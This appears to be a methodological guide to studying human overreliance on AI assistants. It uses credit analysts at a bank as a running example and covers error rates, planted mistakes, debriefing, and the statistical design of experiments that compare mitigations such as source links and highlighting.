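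Comparing how often participants catch the first and last mistakes is simpler but can hide two opposite effects. Participants may become more alert after catching a mistake and less careful as they tire, so the two rates may look the same.

### How often the output should be wrong

The error rate affects people even if they never consciously estimate it. Psychologists have studied this mostly with visual search, in which people look for a target in a series of images. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

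It also seems to affect professionals at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the added mammograms showed cancer, but they were spread out enough that only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed it. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at work.

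The two situations differed in the share of cancers, but the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, because people should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

If people look for AI mistakes the way they search images, a study in which half of the outputs are wrong could find 12% overreliance for mistakes that users would miss 30% of the time in a product that is rarely wrong. These figures are only an illustration, because reading a summary is different from searching an image. But people plausibly miss a larger share of mistakes in text too when mistakes are rare, since checking is then less worthwhile.

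Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe two likely reasons for the effect. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, add mind wandering as a third. This suggests that a short, unusual session in front of a researcher may keep people more attentive than an ordinary afternoon at work.

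In one of their experiments, Kunar and colleagues had 60 people without medical training look for cancers in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained one. They falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of the cancers while most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but they also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not clearly improve. Participants who catch several planted mistakes may change in the same way, becoming more willing to reject any output without getting better at judging it. In another experiment, stressing the medical importance of the task alone reduced misses, so a team should be careful about stressing accuracy in its instructions.

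A second reviewer may not solve the problem if both reviewers expect the output to be correct. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), combining several people's image labels did not remove the low-prevalence effect. When only 10% of the images contained a target, the combined judgement missed more targets than the average individual did.

Some kinds of mistake are also more common than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Suppose the bank's assistant often gives a figure for the wrong year and very rarely leaves out a guarantee. A study with equal numbers of both mistakes would include omitted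 guarantees far more often than they occur in real use, so it would probably underestimate how often analysts overlook them.

Conversely, practice with one kind of mistake may give little help with another. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers added known targets, with feedback, to a search for rare letters. People missed fewer targets, but the benefit depended on how often the same letter had appeared among the known ones. If AI mistakes work the same way, five mistakes of different kinds will cause less carry-over than five missing guarantees. This is uncertain, because an analyst who finds one serious mistake may lose confidence in the assistant altogether.

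A realistic error rate takes a lot of time. If each participant is to see five mistakes and needs three minutes for each output, the session looks like this:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Outputs per person | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 30 minutes |
| 25% | 20 | 1 hour |
| 10% | 50 | 2½ hours |
| 4% | 125 | 6¼ hours |

Putting two mistakes in 20 outputs is often a reasonable compromise, with an error rate of 10% and a session of an hour. A team can also use a long document and put two or three mistakes among 50 correct claims, but a participant who finds one mistake is likely to reread the rest.

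To test how much an AI's error rate affects overreliance, a team can randomly give some participants mostly correct outputs and others many wrong ones, then show everyone the same mistake at the end. Lay participants doing a simplified task would be enough for a first study, since the question is about attention rather than knowledge.

### Planted and natural mistakes

Waiting for the product to make mistakes on its own rarely works. If 4% of outputs are wrong, there is only a 56% chance (1 − 0.96²⁰) that 20 tasks will include at least one mistake.

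One solution is to collect the product's real mistakes and show more of them than people would normally see, as Chen and colleagues did in their think-aloud study. Their models were right 81% of the time on incomes and 75% on biographies, but each participant saw ten cases where the model was right and six where it was wrong, an accuracy of 62.5%. The researchers decided against training a worse model because its mistakes and explanations wouldn't have been realistic for a system that anyone would accept as a decision aid.

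This reasoning applies even more strongly to generative products. An older or weaker language model makes cruder mistakes, so participants who catch them may still miss the current model's mistakes.

Researchers can adjust the results for the extra mistakes. Suppose participants decide correctly in 90% of cases when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong. In a study like Chen and colleagues', where the AI is right 62.5% of the time, their overall accuracy would be 0.625 × 90% + 0.375 × 40% = 71%. With a model that is right 80% of the time, it would be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. But this adjustment assumes that the error rate doesn't change how people treat each output, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that it does.

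Finding natural mistakes in long text takes a lot of expert time. At an error rate of 4%, specialists have to review about 25 outputs to find one mistake, or 300 to find 12. They will also miss some, probably the hardest to notice, and the study will then contain only the easier ones. Specialists can reduce this problem by writing their own list of a company's risks before they read the assistant's list.

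Planted mistakes give the team more control. The team can give half of the participants a correct summary and the other half the same summary with a mistake in it, so that any difference in their decisions comes from the mistake. It can also plant mistakes in tasks that people can check in different ways. Liu and colleagues did this with a chatbot that 77 people used for three tasks. Participants could search the web in the trip-planning task and had the original article in the summary task.

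In the third task, participants ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for surviving on the moon or in a desert, with only their own knowledge to go on. The researchers first gave the task to 54 other people to see where they went wrong. To make the chatbot's ranking believable, they kept items where these people had placed them if the placement was almost correct, and moved others further from their correct places. Matches belong last in the moon ranking, but the chatbot put them third and said they were crucial because oxygen was limited. Participants ranked the items significantly worse with the chatbot than without it.

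The chatbot also defended its mistakes. One participant disagreed with its ranking, discussed the reasons with it and reported that "it convinced me". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that planted misinformation doesn't fully reproduce natural errors, but point out that real models often stick to a wrong answer too. They combined many mistakes into one score for each task. This suited their aim of linking behaviour to overreliance, but a product team would want to know which mistakes people accepted.

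A good compromise is to find a mistake that the product really made and plant the same kind in other cases. The team can then mix ten planted mistakes with ten natural ones and ask a specialist who hasn't seen them to sort the planted from the natural. A specialist who guesses will get about ten right and has only a 2% chance of getting 15 or more. If the specialist gets at least 15 right, the planted mistakes look artificial and the team should rewrite them.

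### Mistakes that appear during editing

Most examples so far involve an output that is wrong from the start. An AI system can also introduce errors later, when someone asks it to reorganise a document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting and earnings statements.

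Each model had to make an edit and then reverse it. In one example, the model split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merged them in date order. A perfect model would have restored the original. A program scored the result against the original, giving more weight to differences that mattered in that field. After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, the three strongest models had lost an average of 25% of the content by this measure.

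Three of their findings are useful for planning mistakes:

- The damage was concentrated. About 80% of it came from occasional severe failures, in which a pair of edits cost at least 10 percentage points, while other edits left the document almost perfect.
- Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest mostly left it in place but changed it. A study that plants only missing paragraphs would therefore imitate the weaker models.
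- Splitting, merging and sorting into categories caused more trouble than small changes to the wording.

These mistakes are hard to catch because the analyst may already have checked the text. She compares a debt figure with the accounts, finds it correct and asks the assistant to reorganise the section by company. The assistant puts the figure under the wrong company. To catch this, she would have to check the figure again. In a study, she could review a correct draft, request the reorganisation and then receive a prepared version with the figure misplaced.

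The bank could also use this method to collect natural mistakes with little effort. It could run its own assistant through pairs of edits and have a program find the differences, leaving specialists only to pick the ones that matter. It should use its current model, because newer models have appeared since Laban and colleagues ran their tests, and performance was improving quickly even among the models they compared. Few people undo every edit they request, so the bank can't use the share of damaged content to predict how often its analysts will meet such mistakes.

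### Deception and debriefing

Researchers can't announce planted mistakes beforehand, because participants would then search for them. But they can withhold this detail without lying. The consent form can say that the assistant may make mistakes and that the researchers will explain the full purpose at the end. It shouldn't overstate the assistant's accuracy. An ethics committee should review the plan, and participants should be free to withdraw their data once they learn about the planted mistakes.

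The mammogram study shows that people can agree in advance to a test whose timing they don't know. All 14 radiologists gave written consent, but they didn't know which cases Evans and colleagues had added. The added patients had invented names, and their results couldn't enter the official records. Radiologists learned that a case was part of the study only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it.

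Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the researchers did and why. When the content is medical or financial, it must also correct any false information they may have learned. The risk is greater when the mistake could affect decisions outside the study. An analyst who remembers the wrong revenue for an invented company will probably do little harm, but if the assistant tells her that lease obligations never count as debt, she may apply this to a real loan the next day. In a medical study, a wrong maximum dose for a real drug could injure someone, while a wrong blood value for an invented patient would do little harm.

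Teams should therefore plant mistakes about the invented case, rather than false general rules, wherever they can. If they need to test a false rule, they should correct it before the participant leaves. Saying that "some answers were wrong" is too vague, so the researcher should show each false claim next to the correct one, with a source, and then ask the participant to answer the question again. Even this may not be enough, because people can remember a claim and forget the correction. A written copy of the corrections to take home would help, and when the false rule could hurt someone, the team should ask the question again a week later.

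People who leave an online study early also need the corrections, so the exit page should include the corrections. A live assistant may make mistakes that nobody planned, so the team has to read the chat logs soon afterwards and contact anyone who received dangerous advice.

Colleagues in the same study may also talk to each other. If the first analyst learns that a guarantee was missing, the twentieth may know before she starts. The team can hold all the sessions within a few days and ask participants not to share the details. It can postpone explaining harmless mistakes until everyone has finished, but it shouldn't postpone correcting a false rule.

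### A plan for the credit analysts

The bank has 24 available analysts and four tasks that fill an 80-minute session. It could give each analyst one wrong output and three correct ones. The wrong output would come third or fourth, after the analyst has seen at least two correct ones. The team would rotate which task contains the mistake, so that six analysts get it in each task.

| Task | Mistake |
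|---|---|
| First look | the summary gives a reason for falling profits that the accounts don't support |
| Credit memo | a debt figure comes from a subsidiary's accounts |
| Covenant check | the ratio is correct, but for June instead of December |
| Guarantees and lawsuits | the list leaves out a guarantee for a sister company |

If 12 of the 24 analysts accept their mistake, the estimated acceptance rate is 50%, with a margin of error of 20 points. That is enough to show that the bank has a problem, but estimates for individual tasks are much less precise. If three of six analysts accept the missing guarantee, the true rate for that task could be from about 12% to 88%.

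A second session a few days later could provide more data. Each analyst would spend an afternoon on twelve covenant checks and guarantee searches, at 15 minutes each, and three of the outputs would be wrong. One of the three would be the covenant check that ignores lease obligations. Analysts could learn a false rule from this error, so the team should save it for this session and correct it with each analyst before she leaves.

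The second session adds 72 decisions, equivalent to about 45 independent ones if the correlation is again 0.3. At 50% acceptance, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points. A quarter of the outputs are wrong, compared with perhaps 5% in real use, and some analysts will have caught the mistake in the first session. The acceptance rate from the second session will therefore probably be too low, and the team should report it separately.

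The difference between the sessions can still suggest what to fix. If analysts accept half of the mistakes in the first session and only a quarter in the second, they can probably find them but don't expect them in ordinary work. If they accept half in both, the mistakes may be too hard to notice or take too long to check. The comparison is rough because the second session covers only two of the four tasks. The team can make it clearer by asking each analyst, at the end, to search a few new outputs for mistakes with no time limit.

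## Testing one mitigation or several

Suppose the bank finds that its analysts accept half of the assistant's mistakes. It could link each claim to its source, highlight doubtful figures, or make analysts answer a question before they accept a summary. It has to test these mitigations first, because they may do nothing or even increase overreliance.

### How mitigations backfire

Helping people check an AI's answers can make them too sure of themselves. Passi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people agreed with 61% of an AI's wrong answers, but only 47% when they also saw background information. However, the information made people more confident in their own judgement, even when the information was wrong. They also discuss a fact-checking experiment in which people found explanations convincing despite contradictions and invented claims, and their accuracy dropped.

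Accuracy figures can mislead people too. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, cite a study in which any statement of the AI's accuracy made people rely on it more, even when the stated accuracy was 50% on a task with two options, which is no better than chance.

Earlier results can help a team choose which mitigations to test. Raees and Papangelis list forced thinking and second opinions as having a positive influence, and common kinds of explanation and displays of the AI's uncertainty as having no effect. Forced thinking is also supported by older work that Cao and colleagues cite, including a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which delaying the AI's suggestion or slowing people down significantly reduced overreliance.

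### Why test one, and why test several

Testing one mitigation at a time makes the cause of any change clear. If the bank adds links, a warning and a pause together, it won't know which helped, and all three may slow its analysts down. Shaw and Nave had this problem when they added rewards and feedback to their puzzles at the same time. A study of one mitigation also needs the fewest people.

But most products have several mitigations on the same screen. If the bank's lawyers require a disclaimer, analysts will always see the links next to it. The links may also add little once analysts have to answer a question about the source. A team that studies each mitigation separately can't learn how they affect one another.

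To rank mitigations, a team has to test them on the same task, with the same mistakes and the same kind of participants, because overreliance differs so much between tasks.

The table compares four designs for 400 participants who each see one mistake. It assumes that people accept about half of the mistakes.

| Design | Groups | Standard error | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
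| One mitigation against none | 200 and 200 | 5 points | 14 points |
| Three mitigations sharing a control group | four of 100 | 7 points | 20 points, or 23 after correction |
| Two mitigations in a factorial design | four of 100 | 5 points for each mitigation, 10 for their interaction | 14 points for each mitigation, 28 for their interaction |
| A full bundle against none, taken apart later | 200 and 200 at first | 5 points at first | 14 points at first |

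### One mitigation against none

In the simplest design, the team randomly gives the mitigation to half of the participants. If p₁ is the acceptance rate without the mitigation and p₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the effect. To detect a fall from 50% to 35%, a study needs 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225, or about 167 people per group and 334 in total.

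Few teams can recruit that many experts. If the bank split its 24 analysts into two groups of 12, it could expect to detect only a very large effect, such as a fall from 50% to 5%. The formula is also only approximate for groups this small. If such a study finds no significant difference, the mitigation may still work well. The bank would do better to have each analyst work both with and without the mitigation, as in a reader study.

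### Several mitigations with a shared control group

A team can compare several mitigations with the same control group instead of recruiting a new one for each. With 400 people and three mitigations, each comparison has 100 people per group, so the standard error rises to √(0.25 ÷ 100 + 0.25 ÷ 100), or about 0.07.

Testing three mitigations also raises the risk of a false positive. If none of them works, the probability that at least one appears to work can be as high as 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance level by three and accept only p-values below about 0.017. To detect a fall from 50% to 35% at this threshold, the team needs about 222 people per group, or almost 900 across the four groups.

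Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) used a shared control group in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. They recruited 120 people online and had them research pairs of cars with a search tool based on GPT-3 and choose the car in each pair with more cargo space for its length. For two pairs the tool was mostly right, but for the third its first answer often contained a wrong measurement.

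One group saw plain text, and another saw red highlighting on numbers the model generated with a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw the same red highlighting, plus green highlighting on the other numbers. On the third pair, 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours.

With about 40 people per group, the experiment could show that highlighting helped but not which kind was better, because the 5-point difference between the two kinds has a standard error of about 11 points.

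An earlier version, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), suggests why highlighting helped. Nineteen people without highlighting asked for the whole comparison in their first query on both the second and the third pair. All of them got a wrong answer for the third pair, and only two asked a meaningful follow-up question. Among people with highlighting who started the same way, 15 of 31 followed up on the third pair, compared with 5 of 24 on the second, where the tool was mostly right. The highlighting therefore prompted extra checking mostly on the third pair, where the tool was wrong.

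The study's conditions favoured highlighting because the model's mistakes usually appeared in red. The researchers had given it the correct measurements for everything except the first query about the third pair. A real product may generate some wrong figures with high probability, and highlighting those in green could make them more convincing.

The rule for choosing what to highlight also matters. Passi and colleagues describe an experiment on code completion in which highlighting code with a low generation probability was no better than highlighting nothing. Highlighting the parts that programmers would probably need to edit helped them work faster and write better code.

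A team can also arrange the groups so that each differs from the last by one feature. Cao and colleagues had lay people judge 15 photographs of skin for signs of cancer, with help from an AI that was right about 12 of them. The first group saw no confidence figure, and the second saw the model's own figure. The third saw a calibrated figure, which the researchers had adjusted so that predictions with 90% confidence would be right about nine times in ten. The fourth saw the calibrated figure as a frequency, such as nine in ten similar cases. Calibration alone did not help significantly, but the frequency format helped people adjust their reliance. Comparing only the first and last groups would not have shown that the format mattered.

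### When the ranking changes

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three mitigations for overreliance on advice from GPT-4o. They recruited 400 people online and divided them into four groups. Each participant answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw prepared advice and answered again.

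One group saw a disclaimer asking them to verify the information. Another saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. A third received reasoning that led towards an answer but had to work out the answer themselves. The control group saw the ordinary advice.

Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. The first two columns of results show what participants did when their first answer differed from the advice. The last two show how often, based on those results, people would wrongly follow or reject the advice if half or a tenth of it were wrong.

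| | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice rejected | Wrong decisions if half of the advice is wrong | Wrong decisions if a tenth is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 56% | 34% | 45% | 36% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 37% | 31% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 43% | 47% |
| Unstated answer | 37% | 42% | 40% | 42% |

If the bank looked only at overreliance, it would choose the unstated answer or the highlighting. But if the bank's assistant is right 90% of the time, both would probably lead to more wrong decisions than no mitigation, because people would reject too much correct advice. This calculation assumes that people respond to advice in the same way whatever the assistant's error rate. The increases in rejected correct advice were also not statistically significant, so the harm is possible but not established.

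The disclaimer was the only mitigation that significantly improved the ratio of correct to wrong advice followed. Its p-value of 0.04 would not meet the stricter threshold of 0.017 for three comparisons. The reductions in overreliance from highlighting (p = 0.01) and the unstated answer (p = 0.002) would meet it.

For the jars, by contrast, none of the mitigations significantly improved the ratio. If any move towards the advice counts as following it, people without a mitigation followed 85% of the bad advice and rejected 9% of the good. When the answer was left unstated, people followed 57% of the bad advice but rejected 33% of the good. Bo and colleagues suggest that people may have found the extra calculation not worth the effort.

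Highlighting may have worked better in the car experiment because people could ask the tool another question. Bo and colleagues' participants saw fixed advice and were asked not to consult other sources, so they couldn't look up a highlighted word they doubted.

All four groups also answered alone first, which is itself a mitigation, so the results may differ for a product that gives its answer immediately. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day. Their participants typically finished in under ten minutes, so the experiment couldn't test whether the effect lasts.

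### Two mitigations in a factorial design

A factorial design lets a team test two mitigations with the same participants. The bank could give 100 people neither mitigation, 100 only the source links, 100 only a question they have to answer before accepting the output, and 100 both. To measure the effect of the links, it would compare the 200 people who have them with the 200 who don't. Half of each group also has the question, so the question doesn't distort the comparison. The bank could measure the effect of the question in the same way, using the same 400 people.

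Each of these comparisons, called a main effect, has a standard error of √(0.25 ÷ 200 + 0.25 ÷ 200) = 0.05, the same as in a study that used all 400 people to test one mitigation. A cautious team would still correct for making two tests, which raises the smallest detectable effect from 14 to about 15 points.

A main effect can be misleading if the mitigations overlap. Suppose the acceptance rates are:

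| | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| Without links | 50% | 40% |
| With links | 42% | 40% |

The question reduces acceptance by 10 points on its own but by only 2 points when people already have links. Its main effect is the average of the two, 6 points, which is wrong for both versions of the product. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 8 points.

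An interaction is harder to detect than a main effect because estimating it means comparing four groups of 100 people instead of two of 200. Its standard error is √(4 × 0.25 ÷ 100) = 0.10, twice that of a main effect. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction as large as a main effect takes four times as many people, and detecting one half as large takes 16 times as many. If 400 people are enough to detect a main effect of 14 points, an interaction of 14 points takes 1,600 and one of 7 points takes 6,400. The 8-point overlap in the table would take about 4,900.

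With 400 people, the bank should therefore treat a non-significant interaction as unknown rather than zero. A factorial design is a good choice if the team mainly wants to know whether each mitigation helps and has no strong reason to expect their effects to overlap. If the only realistic choice is between links alone and links with the question, the team should instead put 200 people in each group.

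### A full bundle first

A team that already knows which mitigations its product will include can compare a version with all of them to a version with none. This directly tests whether the finished product reduces overreliance, and several mitigations together often have a larger effect than any one of them alone. To detect a fall in overreliance from 50% to 30%, the team needs about 91 people in each group.

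If the bundle works, the team can remove one part at a time to see what is unnecessary. This usually takes far more people than testing the whole bundle. For example, if removing the links raises acceptance from 30% to 35%, detecting that difference takes almost 1,400 people per group. Removing a single part can also be misleading if two parts do the same job, because either can make up for the other's absence.

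If a bundle of mitigations has no effect, the team can't conclude that every part is useless. A question might reduce overreliance while a list of sources increases it. The team should look at what participants did, such as whether they opened the sources, before it drops any of the parts.

In the 2026 trial, two nudges given together helped AI-trained physicians: ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case. A hospital could reasonably introduce both, but it wouldn't know whether it needed the traffic light, which requires ratings from three language models for every case.

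Researchers at MIT and the consulting company Accenture compared two sets of mitigations, one larger than the other. They gave 140 of Accenture's research professionals 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles using ChatGPT output. Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* describes three kinds of highlighting: purple for text that matched the prompt or other sources, orange for statements that might be false, and blue for information missing from the output. One group saw all three, another saw two, and a control group saw none.

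Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, reports that participants who saw all three kinds of highlighting found more errors and omissions but took longer. He judges that the version with two kinds, for errors and omissions, best balanced accuracy and time. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, says that adding some friction can improve accuracy without significantly increasing the time people need.

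Comparing the two bundles shows what the purple highlighting added, but the effects of the orange and blue highlighting can't be separated. Chakraborty and Stackpole don't report how many errors each group found, and Chakraborty is Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, so the result is weak evidence for any particular amount of highlighting. The setting is more useful as a model for other studies, because professionals had several days to do work similar to their own.

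The best balance also depends on how serious the mistakes are. If the purple highlighting adds 5 minutes to each summary, 20 summaries take 100 minutes longer. The highlighting is worth having if it catches one extra mistake in those 20 that would have wasted two hours, but not if the mistake would have wasted half an hour.

The groups in this experiment didn't differ in how much more aware they said they had become of which errors to look for. A team that relied on these self-reports would have concluded that the highlighting had no effect.

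### Several mitigations for each participant

Showing every participant every mitigation yields more data from a small sample, but the effects of one mitigation may carry over to the next. An analyst who has had to name a source for each of six summaries may keep looking for sources when she no longer has to name them. She may also work out that the study is about catching mistakes.

Suppose analysts accept 50% of mistakes without the question and 35% with it, a real difference of 15 points. Half of the analysts start with the question, and half of its effect persists after it is removed, so this group later accepts 42.5% of mistakes without it. The average without the question is then about 46%, and the measured difference is only about 11 points.

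Varying the order doesn't remove this error, because the carry-over goes mainly in one direction. The team can analyze only the first condition each person saw, but this leaves only half of the data. Leaving several days between conditions should also help.

Carry-over is less of a concern with links, which people can't use once they're removed, than with a warning that teaches people to be suspicious. A sensible rule is to give each lay participant one version of the product and each expert at most two.

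### Too many combinations

A team may also want to know which mitigation works best for which mistake. With three mitigations, a control group and four kinds of mistake, there are 16 combinations. If each of 400 people sees one mistake, only 25 people see each combination. The difference between two combinations then has a standard error of 14 points, so the team can expect to detect only effects of about 40 points or more.

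Each participant could instead see all four mistakes, which would give 100 people per combination, but seeing one mistake could affect how participants respond to the next. Adding more mitigations soon makes the groups too small. Five mitigations that can each be on or off make 32 versions of the product, and four mistakes bring that to 128 combinations, with about three people for each.

The team can still measure the average effect of each mitigation. In a full factorial design with five mitigations, 200 of the 400 people get each mitigation and 200 don't. But the team can't tell which of the 32 versions is best, or whether the links work for wrong figures but not for missing guarantees. If it searches all 128 combinations for the best result, it will probably pick one that did well by chance.

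It is better to choose the most important comparison before the study starts. The bank might test all its mitigations on a wrong figure and then test only the most effective one on the other mistakes. This could miss a mitigation that works only for omissions, so if the bank is mainly concerned about missing guarantees, it should test all the mitigations on those first.

### A staged plan for the credit analysts

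The bank is considering three mitigations: source links, red highlighting on doubtful figures, and a question such as "Which page supports this figure?" The disclaimer its lawyers require appears in every version, including the control.

First, the bank checks whether the highlighting finds real mistakes, which it can do without participants. Suppose the highlighting marks 60% of wrong figures and 10% of correct ones. In a summary with 50 figures, one of them wrong, it will mark about five correct figures and miss the wrong one 40% of the time. Only about one in nine marked figures will be wrong. Analysts would soon learn to ignore the highlighting, so the bank drops it. A few retired analysts then try the links and the question so the bank can see whether people notice and understand them.

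Next, 400 finance students take part in a factorial study of the links and the question. Each student sees four outputs, and the third or fourth contains a planted mistake that students know enough to find. Checking an output takes about as long as it does at work. Before the study, the bank decides how much it wants overreliance to fall and how many more rejections of correct output it will accept.

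Suppose the links reduce acceptance by 15 points and the question by 4, and neither clearly increases rejections of correct outputs. With a standard error of 5 points, the true effect of the question could be anywhere from an increase of 6 points to a fall of 14. The bank keeps the links and leaves out the question, which would take analysts' time on every summary, but it doesn't claim to have shown that the question is useless.

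The 24 analysts then use the current product on one afternoon and the version with links on another, about a week apart. Half of them start with the links. Each afternoon has 12 short tasks with new cases, and three of the outputs are wrong. With the correlation of 0.3 from the earlier examples, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25 × 0.7 ÷ 72), or about 7 points. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because some mistakes are harder to catch than others and the links may help some analysts more.

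The bank therefore has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 20 points, but less than a 60% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one the links had on students. If acceptance falls by 12 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of about 2 points to a fall of 26. Together with the students' results, that would be a reasonable basis for introducing the links. If acceptance rises by 10 points, the bank should delay introducing the links and ask the analysts how they used them.

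Finally, the bank can give the links to a random half of its analysts first and to the rest a month later. Its logs will show whether analysts with links consult the sources more often, but not whether they catch more mistakes. The bank should check the logs again after three months, because analysts who open the sources for every third summary in the first week may hardly open them once the links are no longer new.
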